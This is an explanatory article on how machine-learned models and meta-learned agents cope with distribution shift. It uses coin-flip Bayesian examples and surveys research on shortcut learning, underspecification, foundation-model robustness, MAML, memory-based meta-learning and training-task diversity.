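# How well meta-learned agents cope with distribution shift, and how Bayesian meta-learning detects changes in tasks

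## Tasks, task distributions and three kinds of change

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a system on many related problems so that it can learn a new one from a few observations. A model trained in the ordinary way on one problem may fail when the conditions of that problem change. A meta-learned system may cope better because it adapts to new observations. But conditions can change in several ways, and a system that copes well with one kind of change may cope badly with another.

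### Training data and the same-distribution assumption

In supervised learning, the standard setting, a developer collects *training data*, which consists of pairs of an input x, such as a photograph, and a label y, such as "cat". The *model* is a function with adjustable parameters that turns an input into a prediction. The *loss* measures how bad a prediction is. In the simplest case, it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the parameters until the average loss over the training pairs is low.

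But the developer cares about pairs that the model has not been trained on. The expected loss over all the data the true distribution could produce is the *risk*. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that developers can rarely obtain all this data, so they minimise the average loss over the training pairs and hope that it is close to the risk. It is close if new pairs come from the same probability distribution as the training pairs, each independently of the others. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) calls this the IID (independent and identically distributed) assumption and describes it as the fundamental assumption behind most machine learning. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a cat door whose detector is never updated, which works as long as the visiting animals resemble those in the training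 pictures.

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define *dataset shift* (also called distribution shift) as any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and the one in use. This definition is too broad to be very useful. For example, if the photographs stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, a model that receives only photographs cannot detect the change. Dive into Deep Learning uses this example to show that robust learning is impossible without some restriction on how the old and new distributions relate. The literature therefore classifies shifts by what stays fixed.

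In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

In *label shift*, the frequency of the labels, P(y), changes, while P(x | y), what the inputs look like for a given label, does not. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) gives the example of a dengue outbreak, in which a larger share of patients have dengue but its symptoms stay the same.

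In *concept shift*, P(y | x) changes. Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so a translation system trained on one region's usage can use the wrong name for the same drink in another.

Which of these is plausible depends partly on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term covariate shift only when the input determines the label, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and label shift only when the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms.

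Terminology still varies. González and colleagues prefer "prior probability shift" to "label shift" and list six further names for it, including "target shift" and "global drift". *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines label shift as a change in the label distribution P(y) while the input distribution P(x) stays the same, which cannot be the same shift that González and colleagues describe. Under that definition P(y | x) must also change, which makes it a concept shift under the definitions above.

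### Tasks and task distributions

These definitions concern a single learning problem, but meta-learning also needs a distribution over problems. A *task* is one learning problem with its own data-generating process, and a *task distribution* is the probability distribution from which tasks come. Baxter (2011) formalised this in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. There, a task is a probability distribution P over input-label pairs, and an environment of tasks has a distribution Q over all such P. In a face-recognition environment, Q puts nearly all its weight on problems like "is this a picture of Mary?". The learner's data come from drawing several tasks from Q and then several examples from each task.

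The scheme also applies to agents that act for reward. In this setting, according to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each task may have its own loss, starting conditions and rules for how actions change the environment. The kind of observation and the episode length are generally the same across tasks.

Coins are the simplest illustration, and *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses them throughout. A mint might strike two kinds of coin in equal numbers, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, with no visible difference between them. Each coin is a task, and the even mix of the two kinds is the task distribution. A learner watches a stream of flips and has to forecast the next one. There is no separate input, only outcomes, so tasks differ only in their bias. The paper uses this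 even mix and also a distribution in which every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Suppose the learner knows the mint but not which coin is on the table. Meta-training, which means training across many tasks so that the system learns how to learn a new one, can bring a system close to this position from examples alone. What should the learner conclude from the flips?

### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

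Before the first flip, the mint settles the matter: the probability that this is the heads-heavy coin is 50%. That is the *prior*, the learner's probabilities for the possible tasks before it has any data from the current one. The *posterior* is the same set of probabilities after the data have come in. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

P(coin | flips) = P(flips | coin) × P(coin) / P(flips)

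If the first flip is heads, the learner multiplies each coin's prior by its probability of landing heads. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the heads-heavy coin and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the tails-heavy coin. These add up to 0.5, the overall probability of heads. Dividing 0.4 by 0.5 gives 0.8, so the learner is now 80% sure that it has the heads-heavy coin.

That 80% is the prior for the second flip. If the second flip is also heads, the weights are 0.64 and 0.04, which gives a probability of 94%. A third heads raises it to 98.5%, and tails on the fourth flip lowers it back to 94%.

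Heads is four times as likely from the heads-heavy coin as from the other, so each heads multiplies the odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin by four, and each tails divides them by four. The odds therefore depend only on how many more heads than tails have come up, not on the order or total number of flips. More flips tend to reduce uncertainty about which coin it is (epistemic uncertainty), but even when the coin is known, its next flip is just as random (aleatoric uncertainty).

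The same method works for more than two coins. The learner multiplies each coin's prior by the probability of the observed flips given that coin, then rescales the results to sum to one.

So far, "prior" has meant both the learner's initial probabilities and the actual proportions in which the mint strikes its coins. Baxter (2019), in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, calls the second an *objective prior*, and sampling from it means sampling tasks from the environment. The two priors are the same in the example because the learner knows the mint. They can differ, and Bayes' rule then still produces confident probabilities from the learner's incorrect prior.

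### A new coin, a swapped coin, a changed mint

Suppose first that the learner finishes with one coin and is told that it is getting another from the same mint. The new coin might land heads 20% of the time, where the old one landed heads 80% of the time. For single flips, this is as large a distribution shift as the mint can produce, but the task distribution hasn't changed, because both coins were drawn independently from it. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for regression problems, where each task is a set of coefficients linking inputs to outputs. A test task with new coefficients drawn from the same prior is a new task, but the task distribution is the same.

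A learner given a new coin needs to make fast inferences from a correct prior. It should drop the old posterior, go back to 50:50 and start counting again, because earlier flips carry no information about this coin beyond what the learner already knows about the mint.

A *task switch* is harder, because someone swaps the coin mid-stream without announcing it. A learner that has seen eight heads and two tails, a typical run for the heads-heavy coin, correctly puts the odds for that coin at 4 to the sixth power, or 4,096 to 1, since heads leads by six. If a tails-heavy coin then replaces it, tails gains on heads by 0.6 per flip on average (0.8 minus 0.2), so a learner that still assumes a single coin needs an average of ten more flips to get back to even odds. A learner that knew of the swap would be at even odds immediately. The delay grows with experience because the learner has more evidence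 from the first coin to undo. After a typical run of a hundred flips, it needs about a hundred more.

So the learner must also infer where one task ended and the next began. Three tails in a row could be due to a swap or to chance, so the learner has to trade off reacting quickly to swaps against learning about each coin accurately. If it starts afresh at every surprise, it never learns any coin's bias well.

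Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, explain the difference in terms of context, meaning the observations that a trained system conditions on when it adapts. In a fixed task, more context usually provides more evidence. After a switch, the earlier observations may be obsolete or misleading, though they may become useful again if the old coin returns. They add that a system can generalise well to new tasks that stay fixed and still fail when the task changes halfway through an episode, or handle recurring switches within a narrow family of tasks and generalise poorly beyond it. A test in which tasks change only between episodes, with a clear description of the task at the start of each, therefore gives little information about how a system handles unannounced switches.

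Papers differ in whether they assume the learner knows the task boundaries, and this assumption is easy to overlook. Harrison, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks*, observed that earlier meta-learning research had focused on data already split by task. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), on continual learning, divides a stream into stretches of constant distribution and assumes the switch points are known unless it states otherwise. Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, study streams with hidden switch points, which they say arguably capture something important about natural language.

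None of this requires the mint to change, because the old coin and its replacement can both come from the same 50:50 process. A *change in the task distribution* happens when the mint starts making different coins, which can happen in two ways.

The mint may keep the same two kinds of coin but change their proportions. If 90% of new coins are now tails-heavy, a learner with the old prior still concludes from one heads that it has the heads-heavy coin with probability 80%. The right answer is now 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. The learner applies Bayes' rule correctly but favours the wrong kind of coin because its prior is out of date. The harm on any one coin is brief. The old prior's odds are off by a factor of nine, and a lead of two flips outweighs that because it shifts the odds by a factor of sixteen. But the learner makes the same mistake at the start of every coin. This is label shift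 again, with the kind of coin as the label and the flip as the input. In a dengue outbreak, too, the same symptom starts to point to a different diagnosis because the proportions of the underlying diseases have changed.

The mint may also strike a kind of coin it never made before, such as a fair one. For a learner that knows only the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, this is an *off-distribution task*, a task to which its prior gives zero probability. Bayes' rule can never correct this, because zero times anything is zero. The learner usually becomes confident in a wrong answer, which is worse than staying undecided. In a hundred flips of a fair coin, heads and tails typically differ by about eight, and a lead of eight gives odds of more than 65,000 to 1 in favour of one of the two known coins over the other. A split that close to even would be very unlikely with either coin, but the posterior doesn't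 reflect this because it only compares the two with each other.

A learner can sometimes cope with an unfamiliar mint. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) adds a distribution over priors above the task distribution, which amounts to training on many mints. It separates test cases whose prior lies within the range covered in training from those whose prior lies outside it. A learner trained this way could infer that it faces a 90:10 mint, whereas a learner that always assumes the 50:50 mint has had the wrong prior since the change.

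To infer that the proportions have changed, the learner needs a record of many coins. Each coin is still of a familiar kind and behaves normally, so flipping a single coin, however many times, could not establish the change. If the mint still struck both kinds equally, a batch of twenty coins would contain two or fewer heads-heavy ones about once in 5,000 batches. If only 10% of its coins were heads-heavy, a typical batch would contain two. A learner that erases its memory after each coin loses nothing while the mint stays the same, but it cannot count the heads-heavy coins in a batch.

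## Why a model trained on a narrow domain fails outside it

The learner in the coin examples failed when its prior no longer matched the mint's coins. A conventionally trained model has no explicit prior over tasks, but it can fail similarly because training selects whatever predicts well in the training data, including patterns that don't hold elsewhere.

### Empirical risk minimisation

The name for minimising the average loss on the training pairs is *empirical risk minimisation*, and the formula is

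f̂ = argmin_f (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n is the number of training pairs, f(xᵢ) is the prediction for the i-th input, yᵢ is its true label and ℓ is the loss. "Argmin" means the function f that makes the average smallest. Nothing in the formula concerns why a feature goes with a label. A sign of disease and a mark left by one hospital's scanner count equally if they lower the average equally. As *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, the method therefore exploits every correlation in the pooled training data, including those that vanish elsewhere.

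Suppose a model has to answer a yes-or-no question about images, both answers are equally common, and each image has two features the model could follow. The stable feature indicates the right answer 85% of the time, both in training and after deployment. The shortcut indicates it 95% of the time in training but only 50% of the time after deployment, which is chance. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average training loss is 0.15 for following the stable feature and 0.05 for following the shortcut, so training selects the shortcut. After deployment, the model's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, while a model that followed the stable feature would have stayed at 85%.

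Using both features doesn't help. If their errors are independent, the shortcut gives odds of 19 to 1 in training and the stable feature about 5.7 to 1, so the most accurate model follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree. It therefore gives the same answers as the shortcut alone. The stable feature affects only the model's confidence, which should be 99% when the features agree and 77% when they disagree. After deployment, the model is right 85% of the time when they agree and 15% when they disagree. The two cases are now equally common, so overall accuracy is again 50%, and the model is overconfident in both cases.

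More data from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of the shortcut's 95% accuracy. Data from places where the shortcut does no better than chance would help, because they lower its average accuracy. Once such data make up more than 22% of the training set, that average drops below the stable feature's 85%, and the stable feature becomes more accurate overall. But this assumes the model can't tell from an image where it was taken. If it can, the lowest training loss comes from using the shortcut where it works and the stable feature elsewhere. The model's behaviour in a new place then depends on which familiar place the new images resemble.

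### Shortcuts, underspecification and overfitting

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In one example, a classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions using little information about the lungs.

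This differs from classical overfitting, in which a model fits accidental features of its particular training examples. An overfitted model does well on those examples and badly on new ones from the same distribution, so the usual test on randomly held-out examples exposes the problem. A model that relies on a shortcut passes this test because the shortcut is a real pattern in the training distribution. In the example above, the model would score 95% on the held-out test.

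The two can also occur together, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes. Once a model uses a shortcut to fit most examples correctly and confidently, their loss is close to zero, so they do little to make it learn other features. It then overfits to the few examples where the shortcut fails. According to *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), networks also rely more on a simple spurious feature than on a more informative one that is harder to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves such a preference mathematically for one simple model.

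In the 85/95 example, the shortcut is the better predictor in training, so the model should learn it in every training run. If the stable feature were also right 95% of the time, the training data would give no reason to prefer either one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models with about equally low risk on the training distribution. These models can behave very differently on other distributions, and which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details of training.

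Their simplest case is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how long they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. With time in days, β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected with the first pair and under 5% with the second. The forecasts differ even with noiseless data and a correct model of the disease, because the early data can't distinguish between the two pairs.

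D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of a network called ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images. The variation between seeds is a separate problem from the low average.

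### Shift in two real applications

Chemists need to know the forces on the atoms in a molecule to simulate how it moves. Quantum-mechanical calculations give these accurately but slowly, so researchers train networks, called machine-learned force fields, to approximate them. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Distribution Shifts For Machine Learning Force Fields*, tested four of the largest open models of the time, trained on between 951,000 and over 100 million structures. They counted a structure as out of distribution if its size, connectivity or typical force was more than one standard deviation from the training average. Even with this low threshold, force errors on such structures were 2 to 10 times larger. Larger forces would produce larger absolute errors anyway, but one model, MACE-OFF, also had larger errors on molecules with unusually small forces.

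They also trained their own network on MACE-OFF's training data. Its average force error was 12.9 meV/Å (millielectronvolts per ångström) on the training distribution and 22.9 on 10,000 new molecules. They then tried *test-time training*, which updates part of the network on the new molecules before it makes predictions. The update uses labels from an approximate physical model that takes little compute, so it needs no new quantum-mechanical calculations. This reduced the error on the new molecules to 19.9, closing about 30% of the gap.

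In a more extreme experiment, Kreiman and Krishnapriyan trained a network on only three molecules, aspirin, benzene and uracil, with 10,000 configurations of each, and then used it to simulate naphthalene and toluene. The simulations were unstable even with time steps 5,000 times shorter, but ran stably after test-time training. They conclude that current networks are expressive enough to generalise better, but that developers don't train them effectively to do so. The experiments support the first claim more directly than the second, because test-time training also gives the network information about the new molecules that the original training data lacked.

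They describe these failures as overfitting to the training distribution. This is broader than the classical use of the word, since the models do well on familiar kinds of molecule.

In pathology, the hospital shortcut that Geirhos and colleagues described has turned up again in much larger models. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 *foundation models*, large models pretrained on broad data for reuse in many applications. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently, and the study measured how far each model's features reflected these differences rather than biology. All 20 had robustness deficits. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, reports that the hospital a slide came from could be predicted from the features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled malignant tissue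 as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

### How far broad pretraining helps

Training on broad enough data might prevent these failures. The 22% calculation gives some reason to expect this, since a shortcut that fails in enough of the training data stops being worth using. Early results showed partial improvement. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a network larger than ResNet-50 and pretrained on a much bigger image collection. On ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects in varied settings, it scored 52.0%, against 25.9% for ResNet-50. This was 34 points below its own ImageNet score, compared with a 50-point drop for ResNet-50. Because the two networks also differed in size, the improvement can't all be attributed to broader training data.

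Luu and Tuchinov (2026) made a better-controlled comparison using 17 public brain MRI datasets in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*. They kept the pretrained models' weights fixed, trained a simple classifier on each model's features from 16 datasets to recognise the type of scan, and tested it on the remaining dataset. Averaged over the ten datasets with several scan types, two models pretrained on many organs scored 0.72 and 0.69 in balanced accuracy, which gives each scan type equal weight. An untrained network scored 0.49. Two models pretrained only on brain MRI scored 0.50 and 0.55, which was not significantly better than the untrained network. So broad pretraining helped more than matching the target organ. But the broad models still scored about 0.25 lower than the 0.97 and 0.93 they reached when the classifier's training and test scans came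 from the same dataset. Broad pretraining gave little or no advantage in predicting a patient's sex, a subtler property.

Luu and Tuchinov also investigated why the gap remained, and found that each model's features encoded the scan type in every dataset, but differently from one dataset to the next. Four methods of removing information about the source dataset failed to improve recognition of the scan type, because they also removed information about the scan type. Luu and Tuchinov suggest that exposure to many scanners forces a model to encode contrast in a shared way, but this remains a hypothesis because each group had only two models.

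Results elsewhere are mixed:

- **Pathology.** Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology foundation models on groups of images chosen to be unlike the training images. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The best models lost about 0.07, while older networks lost up to 0.36. Gains levelled off at around 600 million parameters.
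- **Mammography.** Nguyen, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Foundation Models for Mammography under Domain Shift*, tested 15 models on external datasets and found an average AUC loss of 0.092 on two of three tasks. Further pretraining of a general image model on mammograms slightly improved one task and worsened the other two.
- **Satellite images.** *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a benchmark, EarthShift, in which eight Earth-observation models lost roughly 15–20% on new places, sensors or periods. Models pretrained on ordinary photographs were just as robust.
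- **Language.** Shaib (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that language models, including GPT-4o, had learned to associate sentence patterns with topics, which sometimes overrode what the prompt meant.

Chemistry offers perhaps the strongest case for training on broad data. *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (2026) describes UMA, a family of force fields trained on half a billion structures. Even the smallest version generally matched or beat specialised models across many domains without further training. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) tested that version on unfamiliar types of molecule. On one task, its error was more than ten times its in-distribution error. On another, the two errors were comparable, but the in-distribution error was already relatively high. On some tasks, a model trained from scratch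 beat the fine-tuned foundation models.

The size of the gap alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is good. Broad pretraining often improves accuracy on unfamiliar data, sometimes by a lot, but the evidence suggests it doesn't remove the problem. How much it helps seems to depend on whether the training data vary in the same ways as conditions after deployment, and more data is a poor substitute for that variation. The pathology models show the other limit from the worked example, which is that a model that can identify an image's source can keep a separate shortcut for each source.

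Most of these models also had no chance to learn from the new conditions before being tested. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that do adapt through their input. They receive a table of labelled examples as context and predict new rows without changing their weights. Their AUC still fell under shift, by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the dataset, but the labelled examples all came from the old distribution. To predict voter turnout in the American South, for instance, the models received examples only from other regions, so they adapted to those regions instead of the South.

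## How meta-learning moves generalisation to the learning procedure

The tabular models could adapt to the examples they received, and meta-learning trains this ability. Ordinary training searches for a function that predicts well on new inputs, while meta-training searches for a learning procedure that works well on new tasks. The system still has to generalise, but from the training tasks to other tasks.

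### The two-level objective

The developer collects data from n tasks and splits each task's data into two parts. The system adapts to one part, the context Dᵢ, and then makes predictions for the other part, the held-out data Dᵢ*. Meta-training minimises the average loss on the held-out parts:

θ̂ = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ L(A_θ(Dᵢ), Dᵢ*)

Here θ denotes the parameters shared across tasks, A_θ(Dᵢ) is the predictor produced by adapting to the context, and L is that predictor's average loss on the held-out data. Adaptation is the inner level, and adjusting θ is the outer level.

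Meta-learning is empirical risk minimisation with a whole task in place of each input-label pair. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes the test error on each sampled task as the training error of the meta-learning process. The test error is measured on examples outside the context, because a procedure that merely stored the context would get a perfect score on it.

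With the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the context is the flips so far and the held-out data is the next flip. A system that ignores the context can't do better than 50% accuracy on average, since half the coins favour heads and half tails. One that predicts the majority result of the earlier flips approaches 80%. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the system towards counting flips, although nobody programmed it to.

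Methods differ mainly in how A_θ works. In Harrison and colleagues' general scheme, the system summarises the context and bases its predictions on the summary. This summary is a new set of network weights in gradient-based methods and the network's internal state in memory-based methods, which leave the weights unchanged.

### Adaptation by gradient steps

The best-known gradient-based method is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It learns a starting point from which ordinary gradient descent makes fast progress. Each round of meta-training has four steps:

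1. Draw a batch of tasks.
2. For each task, start from the shared weights θ and take a gradient step on the context: θᵢ′ = θ − α∇L(θ, Dᵢ), where α is the step size.
3. Measure the loss of each adapted copy θᵢ′ on that task's held-out data.
4. Change θ itself so that the sum of these losses falls, then discard the adapted copies.

The last step calculates how a change in the starting point would affect the loss after adaptation. This means differentiating through the gradient in step 2, which requires second derivatives and extra computation.

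A good starting point can be a bad predictor before it adapts. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the loss on task A is θ², and the loss on task B is 0.1(θ − 10)². Ordinary training on both tasks minimises the sum of the losses and gives θ ≈ 0.91. With a step size of α = 0.5, one gradient step on task A reaches its optimum from anywhere, while one step on task B covers a tenth of the distance to its optimum. MAML gives θ = 10, the optimum for task B, because one step from there reaches the optimum for task A. Before adaptation, the total loss is 100 at MAML's starting point and 9.1 at the ordinary one. After one step on each task, it is 0 from MAML's starting point and 6.7 from the ordinary one.

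At test time, the system runs the same gradient descent on the context of the new task. All the weights can change, and the developer can allow more steps than meta-training used.

### Adaptation through memory

A recurrent network reads its inputs one at a time and keeps a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it updates after each input. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) stores what an agent learns in this state. In each trial, the agent plays several episodes in one randomly chosen environment. Besides its observations, it receives its previous action, the resulting reward and a signal that an episode has ended. The hidden state persists between episodes but resets at the start of each trial.

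Training maximises the reward over a whole trial, so exploring early is worthwhile. In a maze, for instance, the best strategy is to search for the target in the first episode and go straight to it in later ones. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes the weight updates, which happen only between trials, as slow learning and the changes in the hidden state as fast learning.

The learned procedures can be very good on familiar kinds of task. Duan and colleagues tested RL² on slot machines with unknown payout rates. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, RL² averaged 83.5 wins. The Gittins index, a method designed for this problem and given the true distribution of payout rates, averaged 82.8, and random choice averaged 49.9. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² did worse than the Gittins index, averaging 438.9 wins compared with 463.7.

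A *transformer*, the kind of network behind current language models, can use the whole context directly instead of compressing it into a hidden state of fixed size. To study how transformers adapt, researchers typically train one on sequences of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, to predict each y from everything before it. Each sequence comes from one task, and the task changes between sequences. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network adapts to a new task only through its input, which is called in-context learning. Under suitable conditions, this training leads to approximately Bayesian predictions, as the next section explains.

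### What each method guarantees on an unfamiliar task

Gradient-based meta-learning and recurrent networks can both approximate any learning procedure that ignores the order of the examples. *Meta-Learning and Universality* (Finn and Levine, 2017) proved that a single gradient step from the right starting point is enough, given a deep enough network and common loss functions. The two approaches differ in how they behave on tasks that meta-training did not prepare the procedure for.

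*On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) calls a learning algorithm *consistent* if it finds the right solution to any task given unlimited data. Researchers conventionally count methods that adapt by gradient descent as consistent, although the paper notes that this is usually unproven for deep reinforcement learning. RL² is inconsistent because its fixed weights may turn an unfamiliar context into a meaningless hidden state, or respond wrongly to a meaningful one, and even unlimited data is not guaranteed to correct these errors. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020) gives the same reason, which is that the adaptation is itself a learned function, and learned functions carry no guarantees on inputs unlike their training data.

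But consistency is a weak guarantee because it concerns unlimited data, while meta-learning is attractive because it needs only a few observations. With five context examples, gradient descent can lower the loss on those examples and still produce a model that predicts badly elsewhere.

Finn and Levine's experiments suggest that, in practice, MAML copes better than memory-based methods with tasks outside the training distribution. They meta-trained networks to infer a sine curve from five points, using amplitudes from 0.1 to 5 and phases from 0 to π. MAML and two memory-based methods did about equally well on curves in these ranges. On curves with amplitudes from 5 to 10 and phases from π to 2π, MAML did better than the other two, and it improved further when given more gradient steps than it had used in training. They found the same advantage in recognising handwritten characters that had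 been sheared or rescaled. MAML was also surprisingly resistant to ordinary overfitting. After 100 gradient steps on 20 characters, its test accuracy had not dropped, while a network trained from scratch fitted the 20 perfectly and failed on others.

These were small networks from 2017, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to large transformers. The two approaches can also be combined. Xiong and colleagues found that memory-based agents usually failed on tasks outside the training distribution, but could adapt to many of them once their weights also received gradient updates.

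### The argument that meta-learning generalises better

The case for meta-learning rests on the premise that training improves what its objective measures. Conventional training does not reward a network for adapting well. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, Irie and Lake (2024) argue that meta-learning provides both an incentive to acquire a skill and opportunities to practise it. They review work that applies this to learning from few examples, recombining familiar parts in new ways, multi-step reasoning, and retaining old skills while learning new ones.

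The argument then holds only if the tasks differ in ways that the system has to discover from the context. For example, the shortcut that was right 95% of the time in training and 50% after deployment could work in some training tasks and fail in others. Fixed weights then can't simply rely on it, but 20 labelled images from the current task show fairly clearly whether it works there, since it would be right on about 19 of them if it does and about 10 if it doesn't. A meta-learned system could therefore use the shortcut where it helps and the stable feature elsewhere, even if nothing in the images indicates their source.

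Meta-learning also relies on the statistical premise that a procedure which works on enough sampled tasks should work on other tasks from the same distribution. This is the usual reasoning about training and test data, applied to tasks instead of individual examples.

Finally, the tasks after deployment have to come from that distribution or be close enough to it, which meta-training can't ensure. Meta-training replaces the assumption that new inputs resemble the training inputs with the assumption that new tasks resemble the training tasks. The new assumption is often more realistic because a broad task distribution can include many kinds of change.

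Each premise after the first can fail, and experiments have isolated each failure.

### Memorising the training tasks

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, studied what happens when a system can solve its training tasks without the context. In their main example, the system sees a picture of an object on a table and must report the object's rotation relative to a reference orientation. Each object is a task with its own reference orientation. For a new object, the system can find that orientation only from the context, which consists of labelled pictures of the object. With few training objects, however, a network can store each one's reference orientation in its weights and recognise the object from the test picture, and it then ignores the context.

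Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0, where I is mutual information. This means that once the test input x* and the weights θ are fixed, the context D has no influence on the prediction ŷ*. Such a system may still do well on new pictures of the training objects, so the developer has to hold out whole objects to expose the problem.

With 50 objects for meta-training and 15 for testing, MAML's mean squared error on the new objects was 5.39. A conditional neural process, which compresses the context into a summary and predicts from that without changing its weights, had an error of 8.48. Yin and colleagues then penalised the information stored in the weights that take no part in adaptation, which discourages memorising each object's orientation and favours inferring it from the context. MAML's error fell to 2.26 and the neural process's to 2.89. Standard weight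 decay, a common remedy for ordinary overfitting, reduced the neural process's error only to 6.86. The memorising solutions also had lower training error than the adapting ones, so choosing the run with the lowest training error would have selected a memorising solution.

MAML still did poorly, even though its gradient steps at test time could in principle let it use the context. Its initialisation was a poor starting point for learning a new object from a few pictures.

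Some problems have a simple remedy. In few-shot image classification, developers usually reassign the label numbers at random for each task, so a character might be class 3 in one task and class 17 in the next. The model then can't infer the label from the picture alone. When Yin and colleagues fixed each character's number instead, MAML correctly identified only 7.8% of new characters in a test with 20 classes and one example of each, where chance is 5%. Their penalty raised this to 83.3%. But shuffling is not always possible. In a system that recommends drugs, each patient is a task and the medical history is the context, and a developer can't assign drugs to symptoms at random.

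Even without complete memorisation, a small number of tasks limits what the training results can show. Yin and colleagues derived an upper bound on the expected error on new tasks. It consists of the training error plus a complexity term multiplied by

√(1/(2(K − 1))) + √(1/(2(n − 1)))

where K is the number of held-out examples per task and n is the number of tasks. With 50 tasks and 10 examples each, this factor is about 0.34. With 10,000 examples each it is 0.11, and it can never fall below 0.10 without more tasks. The bound also assumes that the new tasks come from the training distribution, so it gives no assurance after a change.

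### The number of training tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many training tasks a transformer needs to generalise to new linear regression tasks. Each task is a vector w of eight coefficients. The transformer receives up to 16 examples of an input x and a label y = w·x plus noise, and predicts each label from the examples before it. They drew M vectors from a Gaussian distribution, trained the transformer only on those M tasks, and tested it on new vectors from the same Gaussian.

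This set-up allows a comparison with two ideal learners. One assumes that the true w is among the M training vectors, and averages them with weights

pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the noise variance, so that vectors that fit the examples well count for more. This is the best possible learner for the training tasks. It resembles the coin learner that knows only the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, and it fails for the same reason on anything else. The other ideal learner is ridge regression, which fits the examples by least squares with a pull towards zero. It is optimal if w can be any vector from the Gaussian.

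With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the specialist, performing nearly optimally on those tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks (M) grew, the transformer moved towards ridge regression much faster than the specialist, which also improves as its list of vectors gets longer.

More training on the same tasks made the transformer more specialised when the number of tasks was below a threshold, but brought it closer to ridge regression above that threshold, which lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). The second effect is surprising because a model specialised to the training tasks always has the lowest possible training loss. At 2¹⁵ tasks, the transformer still learned the general method, ridge regression, even though it saw each task about 3,900 times with fresh examples.

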